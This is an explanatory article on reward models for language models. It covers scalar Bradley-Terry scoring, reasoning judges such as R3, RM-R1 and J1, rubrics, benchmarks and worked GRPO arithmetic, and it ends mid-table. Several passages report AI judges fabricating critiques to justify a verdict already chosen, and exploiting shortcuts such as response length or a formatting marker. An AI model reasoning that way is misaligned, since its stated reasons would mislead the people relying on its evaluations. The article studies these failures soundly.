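# Rubric-based and reasoning-based reward models for evaluating language model outputs

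## What a reward model is, and what rubrics and written reasoning add

A reward model, usually itself a language model, scores or ranks the outputs of another language model. Developers use the scores to compare systems, to keep the best of several candidate answers (best-of-N sampling), and to train language models. In training, the language model (called the policy) generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely.

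Some tasks need no reward model because a program can check the output, for example by comparing the answer to a maths problem with the known result or running code against tests. But much of what people ask of language models has no answer key. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an engaging story, whose creativity, pace and plot a program can't easily verify. *The Rules of the Game* (2026), a survey of evaluation criteria for language models, gives the example of a long research report, which has to cover the question, draw on reliable sources and stay consistent with them. People can judge such texts, but not as fast as a training run produces them, so developers train a model to predict what people would prefer.

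### A score learned from choices

The older kind is the scalar reward model, which outputs one number in a single pass and writes no text. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way to train one. Annotators see a prompt with two responses and choose the better one. The developer takes a copy of a language model, replaces its last layer (which would pick the next word) with one that outputs a number, and trains the modified model on those choices.

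The numbers connect to the choices through the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If responses A and B get the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

```
P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))
            = 1 / (1 + exp(-(r(A) - r(B))))
```

and the loss on a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice people actually made:

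```
loss = -log P(chosen over rejected)
```

If two responses score 2.0 and 1.0, the exponentials of their scores are 7.39 and 2.72, so the model predicts a 73% preference for the first. The loss is 0.31 if the annotators chose the first response and 1.31 if they chose the second. Training lowers the average loss by moving scores apart in the direction of the human choices. When the chosen response scores 3 points higher than the other, the predicted preference for it is 95% and the loss is 0.05.

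The formula uses only the gap between the two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%, so a single score means little by itself. In *R3*, Anugraha, Tang and colleagues (2025) make a related complaint about reward models in general: a reader who sees 0.6543 on a scale from 0 to 1 cannot tell whether it measures helpfulness, correctness, coherence or some mixture.

The score can also reflect the wrong feature of a text. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave one reward model three short explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct one, which names quantum superposition, scored 4.48. The same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition" scored 4.47, and a longer sentence with the same mistake scored 4.66. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these scores give the correct explanation about a 50% chance of being preferred to the short wrong one, and the longer wrong one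 a 54% chance of being preferred to the correct one. Liu and colleagues attribute the longer sentence's higher score to its length, but they had to infer this because the model outputs only a number.

### Judges that write

A generative reward model gives its verdict as text. The simplest version barely differs from a scalar model. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) gave a language model a problem and a proposed solution, asked whether the answer was correct, and used the probability of the word "Yes" as the score. But a model that scores by generating text can also generate a rationale first. In one of their examples, two streaming services cost $10 a month each, with 20% off for taking both. The proposed solution treats $10 as the price of the pair and arrives at $8. A conventional verifier scored this solution 0.999. The generative verifier worked through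 the steps, arrived at $16 and marked the line as wrong, with a score of 0.0015 averaged over several sampled rationales.

People often call any language model that evaluates by generating text a judge, whether it was trained for the task or only prompted. Reasoning reward models are judges trained to write an extended chain of reasoning before the verdict. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue for them in *RM-R1* on the grounds that scalar models are often accurate but opaque, while ordinary generative models give reasons that are often too superficial to support a reliable judgement. Their models learn by distillation (imitating the reasoning of a stronger model) and then by GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several outputs sampled for the same prompt. An RM-R1 model starts by solving the problem itself if the question is about maths or coding, and by writing down criteria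 and weights if it is a chat question.

The best RM-R1 model, with 32 billion parameters, averaged 81.5 across three benchmarks, while the best scalar model in the comparison averaged 78.8 and the best ordinary generative model 77.7. On RewardBench alone, however, the same scalar model, with 70 billion parameters, scored 95.1, and no RM-R1 model scored above 91.4. So one kind of reward model does not seem to have simply replaced another. Scalar models also need little computing power. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), which combines scalar and reasoning approaches in one model, notes that elaborate reasoning takes a lot of computing power.

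Judges also differ in what they take in and give back. Anugraha and colleagues define three formats:

- Pointwise: the judge sees one response and gives it a score, typically a whole number from 1 to 5.
- Pairwise: the judge sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one.
- Binary: the judge sees one response and outputs true or false, for instance on whether a summary is faithful to its source.

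Standard reinforcement learning algorithms need a number for each response, and *Think-RM* (2025) points out that a pairwise verdict does not supply one. A developer using a pairwise judge therefore has to convert its preferences into scores or change the algorithm. Scalar models avoid this problem because they score one response at a time, even though they learn from pairs.

### What is in a rubric

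A rubric is an explicit list of criteria for judging an output. The term comes from education, where a rubric tells graders which aspects of an answer to assess and what good and bad work looks like on each. *The Rules of the Game* defines it for language models as a set of items, each with a description and a weight w. A judge gives the response a mark c between 0 and 1 on every item, and the total is the weighted average:

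```
score = (w1*c1 + w2*c2 + ... + wk*ck) / (w1 + w2 + ... + wk)
```

Suppose the prompt is "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue, in under 100 words." Response A gives the right cause but uses the term "Rayleigh scattering" without explaining it. Response B is friendly and plainly written, but it wrongly compares the sky to a mirror that reflects the sea.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
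|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the right cause (air scatters blue light more than red) | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Leaves no technical term unexplained | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Stays under 100 words | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Uses an everyday comparison | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted score | | 0.6 | 0.5 |

A wins, but with equal weights B would win, 0.75 to 0.5, on the same marks. Much of the judgement therefore lies in choosing the weights, and whoever writes them decides how much a factual error lowers the score. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the reward as a weighted sum, without the division. Leaving out the division doesn't change the order of two responses to the same prompt, but across prompts a longer rubric can yield a larger reward.

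Some rubrics contain only one criterion. Each rubric in Kim, Shin and colleagues' *Prometheus* (2023) describes what earns each score from 1 to 5 on its criterion, and the judge also receives a reference answer that would earn a 5. A developer can also give a judge the whole rubric and ask for one overall verdict. *The Rules of the Game* calls this implicit aggregation and notes that it hides each item's contribution. RM-R1 aggregates this way on chat questions. The model writes criteria and weights, discusses both responses and names a winner, but no separate step calculates the weighted sum, so the verdict need not follow from the weights it wrote.

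How much a rubric improves accuracy depends on the task. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) compares a judge that uses learned rubrics with Skywork, a scalar model. Skywork has the higher average on three general benchmarks, 90.3 to 87.2. An open model judging without the learned rubrics gets 87.0, so the rubrics add almost nothing on broad preferences. On precise instructions, such as a ban on a certain letter, the rubric judge leads Skywork by 81.9 to 64.1. It is far behind on safety, but Skywork's developers had trained their model on a dedicated safety dataset.

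### Early history

Researchers trained judges on written rubrics before they trained them to reason at length. In October 2023, Kim and colleagues wrote 50 rubrics by hand for Prometheus, then used GPT-4 to expand them to 1,000 and to write 100,000 responses with feedback and scores. They fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on this data to produce the feedback first and the score second. On 45 rubrics, its scores correlated with those of human evaluators at 0.897, about the same as GPT-4's 0.882. In May 2024, *Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) added pairwise judging by training one model to score single responses and another to compare pairs, then merging their weights. In August, *Generative Verifiers* recast scoring as next-word prediction, mainly for maths. In October, *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to general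 human preferences, using a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. A scalar model and the best generative ones all reached about 73 to 74% on held-out examples from the dataset they were trained on, against 67.75% for the same Llama model with prompting alone. On unfamiliar data, the generative models did better than the scalar one. The reasoning reward models of 2025 built on this work.

### The test sets

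Researchers mostly test judges on static benchmarks, fixed sets of labelled examples. The labels come from quite different places.

RewardBench contains about 3,000 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response, in four sections: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. Wang and colleagues consider it outdated because top models score above 95% and some items contain clues to the correct answer. In its maths items, for example, the correct solution has its result in a box, while the incorrect one has it after the words "# Answer". *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder successor with one correct response among four. Leading models score at least 20 points lower on it.

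RM-Bench tests whether reward models can detect subtle errors and whether they favor style over correctness. The same model writes both the correct and the incorrect response, each in concise, detailed and formatted versions. On the hard comparisons, where the incorrect response has the more elaborate style, the leading scalar reward model of the time had an accuracy of 46.6%, worse than random guessing.

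*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) contains 350 pairs of answers to difficult questions in general knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, one objectively right and one wrong. When GPT-4o then judged which answer was right, it did only slightly better than chance.

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) covers 49 kinds of real request with over 18,000 pairs, plus lists in which the judge must rank the winner above every loser. GPT-4 labeled the data. Human annotators who checked a sample agreed with GPT-4 on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs.

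FeedbackBench is the test set Kim and colleagues made for Prometheus, in which a judge scores each response from 1 to 5 on a given rubric. Half of the test set reuses the training rubrics, and the other half has new ones. The labels here also come from GPT-4, which received a target score and wrote a response to match. Researchers report the correlation between the judge's scores and the labels, often as Kendall's tau, which is the share of response pairs that the judge and the labels put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

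HelpSteer3-Preference (HelpSteer3 for short) has 40,476 human-labeled samples. Three to five annotators compared the two responses in each sample, on a scale from the first being "much better" to the second being "much better", and gave a reason in one or two sentences. Those reasons make it possible to compare why people chose a response with why a judge did, which labels alone do not allow.

### Measuring agreement

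Accuracy is the share of examples on which the judge's verdict matches the label. Guessing gets 50% on pairs and 25% with four options.

Many judges favour a response because of its position in the prompt, and position-consistent accuracy corrects for this. Tan and colleagues show the judge each pair twice, with the order swapped, and count contradictory verdicts as wrong, but one correct verdict and one tie as correct. If the order is random, a judge that always picks the first response gets about 50% on ordinary accuracy but 0% on position-consistent accuracy. A judge that flips a coin each time gets 25% on the position-consistent measure. A position-consistent 60% is therefore a better result than an ordinary 60%, and the two figures are not directly comparable.

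Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among raters after a correction for chance:

```
alpha = 1 - (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)
```

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as much as chance would predict. If two annotators choose between A and B on ten pairs and agree on eight, the observed disagreement is 0.2. If both letters are equally common overall, chance disagreement is about 0.53 and alpha is 0.62. If the annotators instead agree on A eight times and split on the other two pairs, chance disagreement falls to 0.19 and alpha is slightly below zero. Raw agreement is 80% in both cases, but in the second the annotators never both chose B, so there is no evidence that they can recognise a B consistently. Alpha also works with more than two raters, with missing ratings, and with graded scales, where large disagreements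 can count for more than small ones.

Wang and colleagues report a related measure, weighted Cohen's kappa, of 0.89 for HelpSteer3. They calculated it after discarding outlying annotations and the samples with the largest disagreements, so it probably overstates how much people agree on such questions before filtering. Lambert and colleagues put the maximum accuracy on some older preference sets at 60 to 70%, because the annotators disagree. A judge that scores 68% on such a set may have little room to improve.

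### Four questions that need different evidence

Only human labels can directly show whether a judge agrees with people. A high score on RMB or FeedbackBench mainly shows agreement with GPT-4, and the human check on RMB suggests how much that can differ from agreement with people.

Testing a reward model's agreement on new tasks requires material that differs from its training data. Prometheus models do well on FeedbackBench, but Kim and colleagues themselves describe it as an in-domain test for those models. Testing on unfamiliar data matters because Mahan and colleagues found that models that performed equally well on familiar data differed on unfamiliar data.

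The clearest way to test whether written reasoning helps a reward model is to compare the same model with and without it. RM-R1 and a scalar model also differ in base model, size and training data, so a difference in their results can't be attributed to the reasoning alone.

A judge's accuracy doesn't show whether its reasoning causes its verdict, since it could choose a response first and produce fitting reasons afterwards. *RubricBench* (2026) warns that generative judges without explicit constraints often do this, fabricating critiques to justify a biased judgement. Some training data is also written in that order. In one of their methods, Mahan and colleagues gave a model the correct verdict, had it write the reasons, and then trained the judge on the result. An experimenter can test whether such a judge relies on its reasons (their faithfulness) only by changing the reasoning and seeing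 whether the verdict changes too.

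## How judges are trained to reason

Developers teach a judge to reason mainly through distillation and reinforcement learning. In distillation, the judge learns to imitate a stronger model's written judgements. In reinforcement learning, the judge writes its own judgements, a program compares each verdict with a known label, and training makes the judgements with correct verdicts more likely. R3 uses only distillation, while RM-R1 uses both methods. Both papers date from May 2025, though R3 has since been revised.

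### R3: imitating judgements under any rubric

Anugraha and colleagues built R3 to take the rubric as part of its input, so a user can change the criteria without retraining the model. They call it "rubric-agnostic" because it accepts any rubric, though it still needs one. The judge reads an instruction, an input, one or two responses and a rubric. It then writes a reasoning trace (text that works through the problem), a short explanation and a verdict.

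Few existing datasets had all of these parts. Anugraha and colleagues started from 45 public sources with more than 4 million examples, including preferences between chat responses, pairs of better and worse solutions in maths and code, and ratings of summaries. Where a source gave only correct answers, they took wrong ones from its multiple-choice options or had GPT-4.1 mini write them.

Having a large reasoning model judge 4 million examples would have cost too much, so they cut the collection to 20,000. They set a quota for each dataset by hand and then looked for variety within it. They turned each example into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and grouped the embeddings into clusters. A quarter of the selection from each cluster came from nearest its centre. They picked the rest one at a time using a score called maximal marginal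 relevance:

```
score = 0.5 * (similarity to the cluster's centre)
      - 0.5 * (similarity to the closest example already chosen)
```

A candidate with a similarity of 0.9 to the centre but 0.95 to an example already chosen scores -0.025. A candidate with similarities of 0.7 and 0.3 scores 0.2 and is chosen instead, because it is still on topic and adds something new. This selection method seems to have helped, since an R3 model with 14 billion parameters scored 83.5 on RM-Bench with it and 77.0 with random selection.

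For pairwise comparisons and true-or-false questions, the team then used rubric templates in three different wordings so that the judge would not depend on one phrasing. For scores from 1 to 5, they kept a dataset's own rubric if it had one and otherwise had GPT-4.1 mini write one for the task.

DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, then judged all 20,000 examples. About a fifth of its traces were too long or repetitive, and GPT-4.1 mini summarised those above 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words). Two filters followed:

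- The first removed every example on which DeepSeek-R1's verdict differed from the label. This left 13,772.
- The second removed easy examples. A small model, Qwen3-4B, judged each remaining example five times without reasoning, and the team dropped the ones it got right every time. This left 3,949.

The first filter removed some kinds of examples much more often than others. Judging by the shares that Anugraha and colleagues report, DeepSeek-R1 matched the label on about 80% of the pairs but only about 41% of the examples scored from 1 to 5, where it had to give the exact score. The filter kept more than 90% of the maths pairs but only roughly 40% of the examples from UltraFeedback, a collection of rated chat responses. The filtered data therefore leans towards maths and code, and it contains no examples where DeepSeek-R1 disagreed with the label.

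A correct verdict can still come with poor reasons, so the authors also rated about 100 sampled traces by hand. On a scale from 1 to 3, the traces averaged 2.9 for factual correctness and 2.8 for logical coherence. However, the authors were rating their own data, and neither measure shows whether a trace contains the reasons people had for their choice.

During training, the judge receives the input and predicts the teacher's text one token at a time. The loss for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the judge gave to the token the teacher wrote. Anugraha and colleagues trained separate models on the 14,000 and the 4,000 examples.

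### RM-R1: a judge that writes its own rubric

R3 is given a rubric, while RM-R1 writes its own or, for some tasks, its own solution instead. Following a prompt from Chen and colleagues, RM-R1 first classifies the task as "reasoning" (maths, code, specialist knowledge or several steps of inference) or "chat" (open conversation, style, safety and general help). For a chat task, it writes a rubric and justifies the criteria and weights, then evaluates the responses, quoting or summarising them, before naming a winner.

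Their main example is a user who typed "symptoms of sickle-cell disease". Response A is a bare list of eleven symptoms, among them jaundice, swollen hands and feet, and vision loss. Response B introduces the disease, explains seven symptoms and recommends seeing a healthcare provider. Chen and colleagues gave the pair to RM-R1 and to a second judge that had learned by reinforcement learning without any imitation first. Both started from the same 14-billion-parameter model, and both wrote a rubric:

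| Criterion | Reinforcement learning only | RM-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 40% | |
| Accuracy | | 40% |
| Comprehensiveness | 30% | 30% |
| Clarity and organisation | 30% | 20% |
| Helpfulness | | 10% |
| Verdict | A | B |

The first judge's explanation praised A's wide range of symptoms and clear layout but did not address whether the symptoms were correct. According to RM-R1's explanation, accuracy matters most in a medical answer, and "painful red or yellow skin lesions" and "vision loss" are not typical of the disease. RM-R1 chose B, the correct verdict according to the label.

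RM-R1's rubric does suit the question better, which Chen and colleagues attribute to what the model learned from imitation. Its medical reasoning is less convincing, because vision loss is a known complication of sickle-cell disease, in which misshapen cells can block blood vessels in the retina. RM-R1 also gave A no credit for jaundice and swollen hands and feet, two classic signs that B leaves out. It therefore reached the labelled verdict partly through a doubtful claim, which checking only the verdict would not reveal.

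#### The training data

Chen and colleagues trained RM-R1 on about 72,000 pairs, most of them from the public Skywork preference dataset. They first removed about 30% of that dataset, in which the rejected responses consistently contained a formatting marker that the accepted ones lacked. A judge could have learned to get those pairs right by looking for the marker, regardless of what it wrote in its rationale.

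RM-R1 used about 8,700 of its preference pairs for distillation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the first round of judgements and got about a quarter of the verdicts wrong, mostly on harder chat questions. For those pairs, OpenAI's o3 received the prompt, the wrong judgement and the correct verdict, and wrote a new judgement that reached the correct verdict. R3 instead filters out the examples that its teacher gets wrong. RM-R1's approach keeps hard cases in the training data, but about a quarter of the rationales come from a model that was given the answer in advance.

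Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a judge called DeepSeek-GRM in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*. When the prompt included the correct answer as a hint, the model sometimes took shortcuts in its critique, especially on reasoning tasks. Critiques written with and without the hint were still both useful for training. Removing the hinted critiques lowered the average score of the imitation-trained judge from 68.8 to 68.0, and removing the unhinted ones lowered it to 67.4. The larger drop may partly reflect the number of critiques removed, since the team sampled only one hinted critique per question but several unhinted ones.

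#### Why imitation might not be enough

Chen and colleagues worry that a judge trained only by imitation will rely on superficial patterns, and they give a short mathematical argument. Suppose a judge could use a robust feature, such as whether a response is correct, or a trivial one, such as whether it is longer, and that the two features disagree in 10% of good judgements and 40% of bad ones. If 70% of all judgements are good, the features disagree in 19% overall. In a dataset of only good judgements, they disagree in just 10%, so fewer cases can teach the judge to ignore length. Reinforcement learning also lets the judge produce bad judgements and gives it less reward for them.

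The argument holds only if the features disagree more often in bad judgements, which seems plausible. It shows that filtered data is less informative on this point, but not that reinforcement learning will pick up the robust feature.

### How GRPO works on a judge

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO to train language models on maths. GRPO adapts proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the expected reward, and then reinforces outputs that score higher than predicted. GRPO replaces the critic's prediction with the average reward of several outputs sampled for the same prompt, which saves the memory the critic would use (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

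When developers use GRPO on a judge, the judge is the model in training, and a simple rule provides its rewards. RM-R1's version goes like this:

1. The judge receives a pair of responses with a known label and writes seven separate judgements.
2. Each judgement earns +1 if its verdict matches the label and -1 if it does not.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the judgement's advantage.
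4. An update raises the probability of every token in the judgements with a positive advantage and lowers it in those with a negative one.
5. Two restraints keep the updates small. A limit, called clipping, removes the incentive to push a token's probability more than 20% in the favoured direction, and a penalty grows as the judge drifts away from the model it was before this stage.

In symbols:

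```
advantage  = (reward - mean reward of group) / standard deviation of group

ratio      = token's probability now / token's probability when sampled

token term = min( ratio * advantage,
                  clip(ratio, 0.8, 1.2) * advantage )

objective  = token terms, averaged over each judgement and then over the group
             - 0.001 * (divergence from the starting model)
```

In a group of four judgements with rewards of +1, +1, -1 and +1, the mean reward is 0.5. The deviations from the mean are 0.5, 0.5, -1.5 and 0.5, so the variance is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.87. Dividing each deviation by the standard deviation gives advantages of 0.58, 0.58, -1.73 and 0.58. The wrong judgement gets three times as much weight as each right one because it is outnumbered three to one.

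Suppose a token in the first judgement had a probability of 10% when the judge wrote it, and updates have since raised this to 13%. The ratio is 1.3, but clipping caps it at 1.2, so the token contributes 0.69 to the objective instead of 0.75, and raising its probability further would not increase that contribution.

If all four verdicts in a group are correct, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. This is common with easy pairs. A judge that gets a certain pair right 90% of the time will be right on all seven verdicts in 48% of groups of seven. Groups with only wrong verdicts also provide no signal, which matters more because a bias strong enough to mislead the judge every time goes uncorrected on that pair. Larger groups make uniform results less likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that developers often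 sample many more outputs per prompt with GRPO than with older methods, since an output's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group.

The standardisation also makes the size of the rewards irrelevant. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the usual formula for problems with checkable answers, which uses rewards of 1 and 0. Three right verdicts and one wrong one have a mean reward of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so the advantages are again 0.58 and -1.73.

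### What earns a reward

When a judge compares a pair of responses, the standard reward depends on whether it chooses correctly. Some developers use +1 for a correct choice and -1 for an incorrect one, while others use 1 and 0. Many have also tried a bonus for correct formatting and found it of little use. Chen and colleagues saw no significant difference in performance when they added one, and they think this is because their judge had already learned the format by imitation.

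Scores are less straightforward. When DeepSeek-GRM rates a single response, it earns +1 only if its score equals the label exactly, so a near miss costs as much as a wild guess. A developer who wants to give partial credit can use a scaled squared error. On a scale from 0 to 9, where the largest possible error is 9, the reward would be

```
reward = 1 - (predicted - true)^2 / 81
```

A prediction of 7 for a true score of 5 gets a reward of 1 - 4/81, or 0.95. GRPO compares this reward only with others in the same group. If four judgements of the same response predict 5, 7, 5 and 6, their rewards are 1, 0.95, 1 and 0.99, and their advantages are 0.76, -1.68, 0.76 and 0.15. Despite its high reward, the prediction of 7 gets almost the same penalty as the wrong verdict in the earlier group of four.

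Squared error also rewards cautious predictions. Suppose a judge can't tell apart a group of responses, half with a true score of 2 and half with a true score of 8. Always predicting 5 earns an average reward of 0.89, while always predicting 2 earns 0.78. A judge trained this way may learn to give middling scores when it is unsure, even where no label is middling. Under the exact-match rule, predicting 5 would earn no reward in this example.

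#### The same credit for every reason

All of these rewards depend only on the verdict, and GRPO gives every token in a judgement the same advantage. Suppose that, in the group with three correct verdicts, two judgements cite a factual error in the rejected response, while the third cites the greater length of the preferred one. All three get an advantage of 0.58, so the update makes the remark about length more likely along with the rest. Every token in the wrong judgement gets -1.73, including those in any sentence that describes a response accurately.

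Over many examples, the reward favours good reasons to some extent, because they lead to correct verdicts more often. For example, suppose a judge's rationales are sound half the time and irrelevant the other half. The sound ones lead to the right verdict in 90% of cases and the irrelevant ones in 50%, which is no better than guessing. If correct verdicts are rewarded with +1 and incorrect ones with -1, sound rationales receive an average reward of 0.8 and irrelevant ones 0, so training should shift the judge towards sound rationales. But 36% of its correct verdicts still come with irrelevant reasons, and each of those receives the same +1 reward as a correct verdict with sound reasons.

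This is a bigger problem for judges than for models that solve maths problems, because a faulty comparison of two responses still picks the right one half the time, while a faulty derivation rarely reaches the right number. If a shortcut predicts the labels as well as sound reasons do, as the formatting marker in the Skywork data could have done, a reward based on the verdict can't distinguish the shortcut from sound reasoning. Some researchers therefore reward the rationale as well.

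### How much each stage adds

Chen and colleagues tested RM-R1's recipe by adding one component at a time to a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters and measuring its accuracy on RewardBench:

| Training | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.5 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 | 89.5 |
| + rubrics | 93.0 | 82.5 | 90.8 | 94.2 | 90.1 |
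| + task classification | 92.3 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 | 90.8 |
| + distillation (RM-R1) | 95.3 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 91.4 |

They conclude that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient. The table supports a milder conclusion, because reinforcement learning alone provides 3.7 of the 5.6 points that the full recipe gains. The other components add 0.6 or 0.7 points each, and differences that small could be partly due to chance on a test of about 3,000 pairs. They also say distillation improves every axis, but accuracy in the reasoning section fell by 1.1 points when they added it. Most of its benefit came from ordinary chat, where the judges without distillation had become worse than the untrained model.

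Distillation is also effective by itself. A judge that only imitated the 8,700 teacher judgements scored 89.0 on RewardBench, almost the same as the 89.5 from reinforcement learning alone. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern with DeepSeek-GRM. Its average score across four benchmarks was 66.1 before either stage, 68.8 with imitation only, 68.7 with reinforcement learning only and 69.9 with both. Either stage alone seems to provide most of the gain, and adding the other contributes less.

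Distillation may also make reinforcement learning more stable. Chen and colleagues compared two training runs of a 14-billion-parameter model. Without distillation, the model's judgements grew longer during training, but the reward dropped sharply near the end. With distillation, the judgements started long, became shorter, and then lengthened again while the reward rose smoothly. Distillation may not explain the whole difference, because the runs also used different rewards, with only the first including a bonus for correct formatting.

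#### Is reinforcement learning worth its cost?

Anugraha and colleagues compared imitation with reinforcement learning for R3, training a 14-billion-parameter model on their 14,000 examples each way. Imitation scored 90.2 on RewardBench and 83.5 on RM-Bench, and reinforcement learning scored 89.7 and 83.8. They chose imitation, which took about 8 hours on an H100 graphics processor, compared with 112 for reinforcement learning.

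They also split the data, using 7,000 examples for imitation and the other 7,000 for reinforcement learning. This scored 75.7 on RM-Bench, 7.8 points below imitation on all 14,000, although they describe the two results as about equally good. Imitation on 7,000 examples without reinforcement learning scored practically the same (75.6). Both scores are below the 81.5 of the same model before any training. Something other than the amount of data may have gone wrong in these runs, so they are weak evidence about combining the two methods.

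A comparison of R3 with RM-R1 may also favour imitation. When both start from the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, each scores 85.2 on RewardBench, and R3 leads by 75.2 to 70.2 on RM-Bench. R3 uses 14,000 training examples and no reinforcement learning. However, it also has a different teacher and different data, either of which could explain its lead on RM-Bench.

Imitation requires a stronger model to imitate, and R3's filter removes every example that the stronger model gets wrong. Reinforcement learning needs only labels, so developers can use it even when they have no stronger model to copy.

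### Other recipes from 2025

Four other reasoning judges from 2025 use the same ingredients in different proportions.

*JudgeLRM* (2025) describes the simplest method, training models with 3 and 7 billion parameters by reinforcement learning alone on the training set of an earlier judge, JudgeLM. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, JudgeLRM scores 75.2 on RewardBench, ten points below the smallest RM-R1 model built on Qwen2.5. The two were trained on different data, so the gap may not be due to JudgeLRM's lack of distillation.

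The judges in *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) also learn to judge without imitating any judgements, but they start from models that have already learned to reason at length by imitating DeepSeek-R1 on other tasks. They train on about 420,000 pairs, many of them synthetic. To make some of these, the team had small models answer questions with known answers, checked the results with a program, and paired a correct response with an incorrect one. Training raised the share of the largest judge's judgements that showed signs of reflection, such as rechecking an earlier step, from 53% to 63%.

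These judges can't declare a tie, and they compare exactly two responses at a time, so ranking more than two takes a tournament. A knockout among eight responses needs seven comparisons to find a winner. A round robin needs 28, and the team converts the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Each response's rating can serve as a reward when training another model.

DeepSeek-GRM scores any number of responses from 1 to 10 in a single judgement, so it doesn't need tournaments. Like RM-R1, it first writes its own criteria, which Liu and colleagues call principles, but its imitation data comes from a different source. Liu and colleagues sampled judgements from general models with no special training as judges, then removed the wrong judgements and any question that the model got right on every attempt. In the reinforcement learning stage, the judge receives a reward of +1 if it gives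 the best response the highest score and -1 otherwise. The order of the other responses doesn't affect the reward, so the judge isn't penalised for ranking the second-best response last.

#### J1: labels by construction

Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the judges in *J1* without human preference labels. For 17,000 real user prompts, they had a language model write an altered version of the prompt and answer it. If a user asks for a vegetarian lasagne, the altered prompt might ask for a beef lasagne, and the beef recipe becomes the worse response to the original request. Another 5,000 pairs contained a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem. Because the pairs were made this way, the better response was known in advance. The judges probably got a narrower kind of practice as a result, since a response to the wrong request is easier to describe than a response that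 people merely like less.

J1 also addresses position bias. In one version, the judge sees each pair of answers in both orders and earns a reward only if both verdicts are correct. Whitehouse and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter judge on pairs of correct and incorrect answers from the PPE benchmark. The stricter reward raised position-consistent accuracy from 39.1% to 43.9%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 59.2% to 58.4%. In 29% of cases, the verdict still changed when the answers were swapped.

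Another version scores each response separately, so the order of the responses cannot bias it. Whitehouse and colleagues had only pairs to train it on, not scores, so they had the judge score both responses independently and rewarded it if the better one got the higher score. This judge reached a position-consistent accuracy of 53.8% and gave tied scores in 9% of cases. Its training also links reasons to reward less directly than the other recipes do, because the rationale for one response can gain or lose its reward depending on the score of another response that the judge did not see when writing it.

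One of their side experiments suggests how much results vary by chance. They compared a reward of 1 for correct verdicts and 0 for wrong ones with a version that penalises wrong verdicts. If they used the standard GRPO formula, the two should be equivalent, because standardising the rewards removes the difference. Yet adding the penalty lowered the RM-Bench score from 73.4 to 70.8 and raised the JudgeBench score from 42.0 to 44.9. The RewardBench scores differed by only 0.3. Gaps of two or three points between recipes on RM-Bench and JudgeBench may therefore reflect only variation between training runs.

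## Who writes the rubric, and how much its quality matters

A rubric can come from people, from a stronger model or, as in RM-R1, from the judge itself. Human-written rubrics cost the most. For the test set *RubricBench*, released in March 2026, two annotators independently wrote criteria for each of the 1,147 examples, and a senior reviewer merged their versions. A judge can write a rubric for any prompt in seconds, but it may leave out the same points it would have missed without one.

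It also matters whether the writer can see the responses. RubricBench's annotators saw only the prompt, so they couldn't adapt their criteria to a response they liked. A writer that sees both responses can target the differences between them, but it can also pick a winner first and then write criteria that favour that response.

### Criteria and reference answers

Some rubrics, such as those in Prometheus, come with a reference answer, which is an example of a good response rather than a description of what one does. Suppose a user asks for the smallest possible sum of two whole numbers whose greatest common divisor is 8 and whose least common multiple is 112. One criterion could be that the response considers every pair that fits. To apply it, the judge has to find the pairs itself (8 and 112, and 16 and 56). If the judge has the reference answer, 72, it only has to compare the response's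 answer with that number.

A criterion can also contain the answer. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) print several rubrics that language models wrote for this problem, and two include a check for whether the response gives the least value "as 72". The models had either solved the problem or taken the answer from one of the responses, which they could see. A judge that does better with such a rubric may do so simply because the rubric gives it the answer.

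### How far self-written rubrics fall short

The pairs in RubricBench come from HelpSteer3, RewardBench 2 and another preference benchmark, PPE. The team kept pairs with complicated instructions, pairs in which the worse response looks better (because it is longer, better formatted or more confident), and pairs on which judge models made at least two reasoning errors. Each human rubric has 2 to 10 yes-or-no questions. Seven judges then compared the responses under three conditions, with these accuracies:

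| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric | Human minus own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
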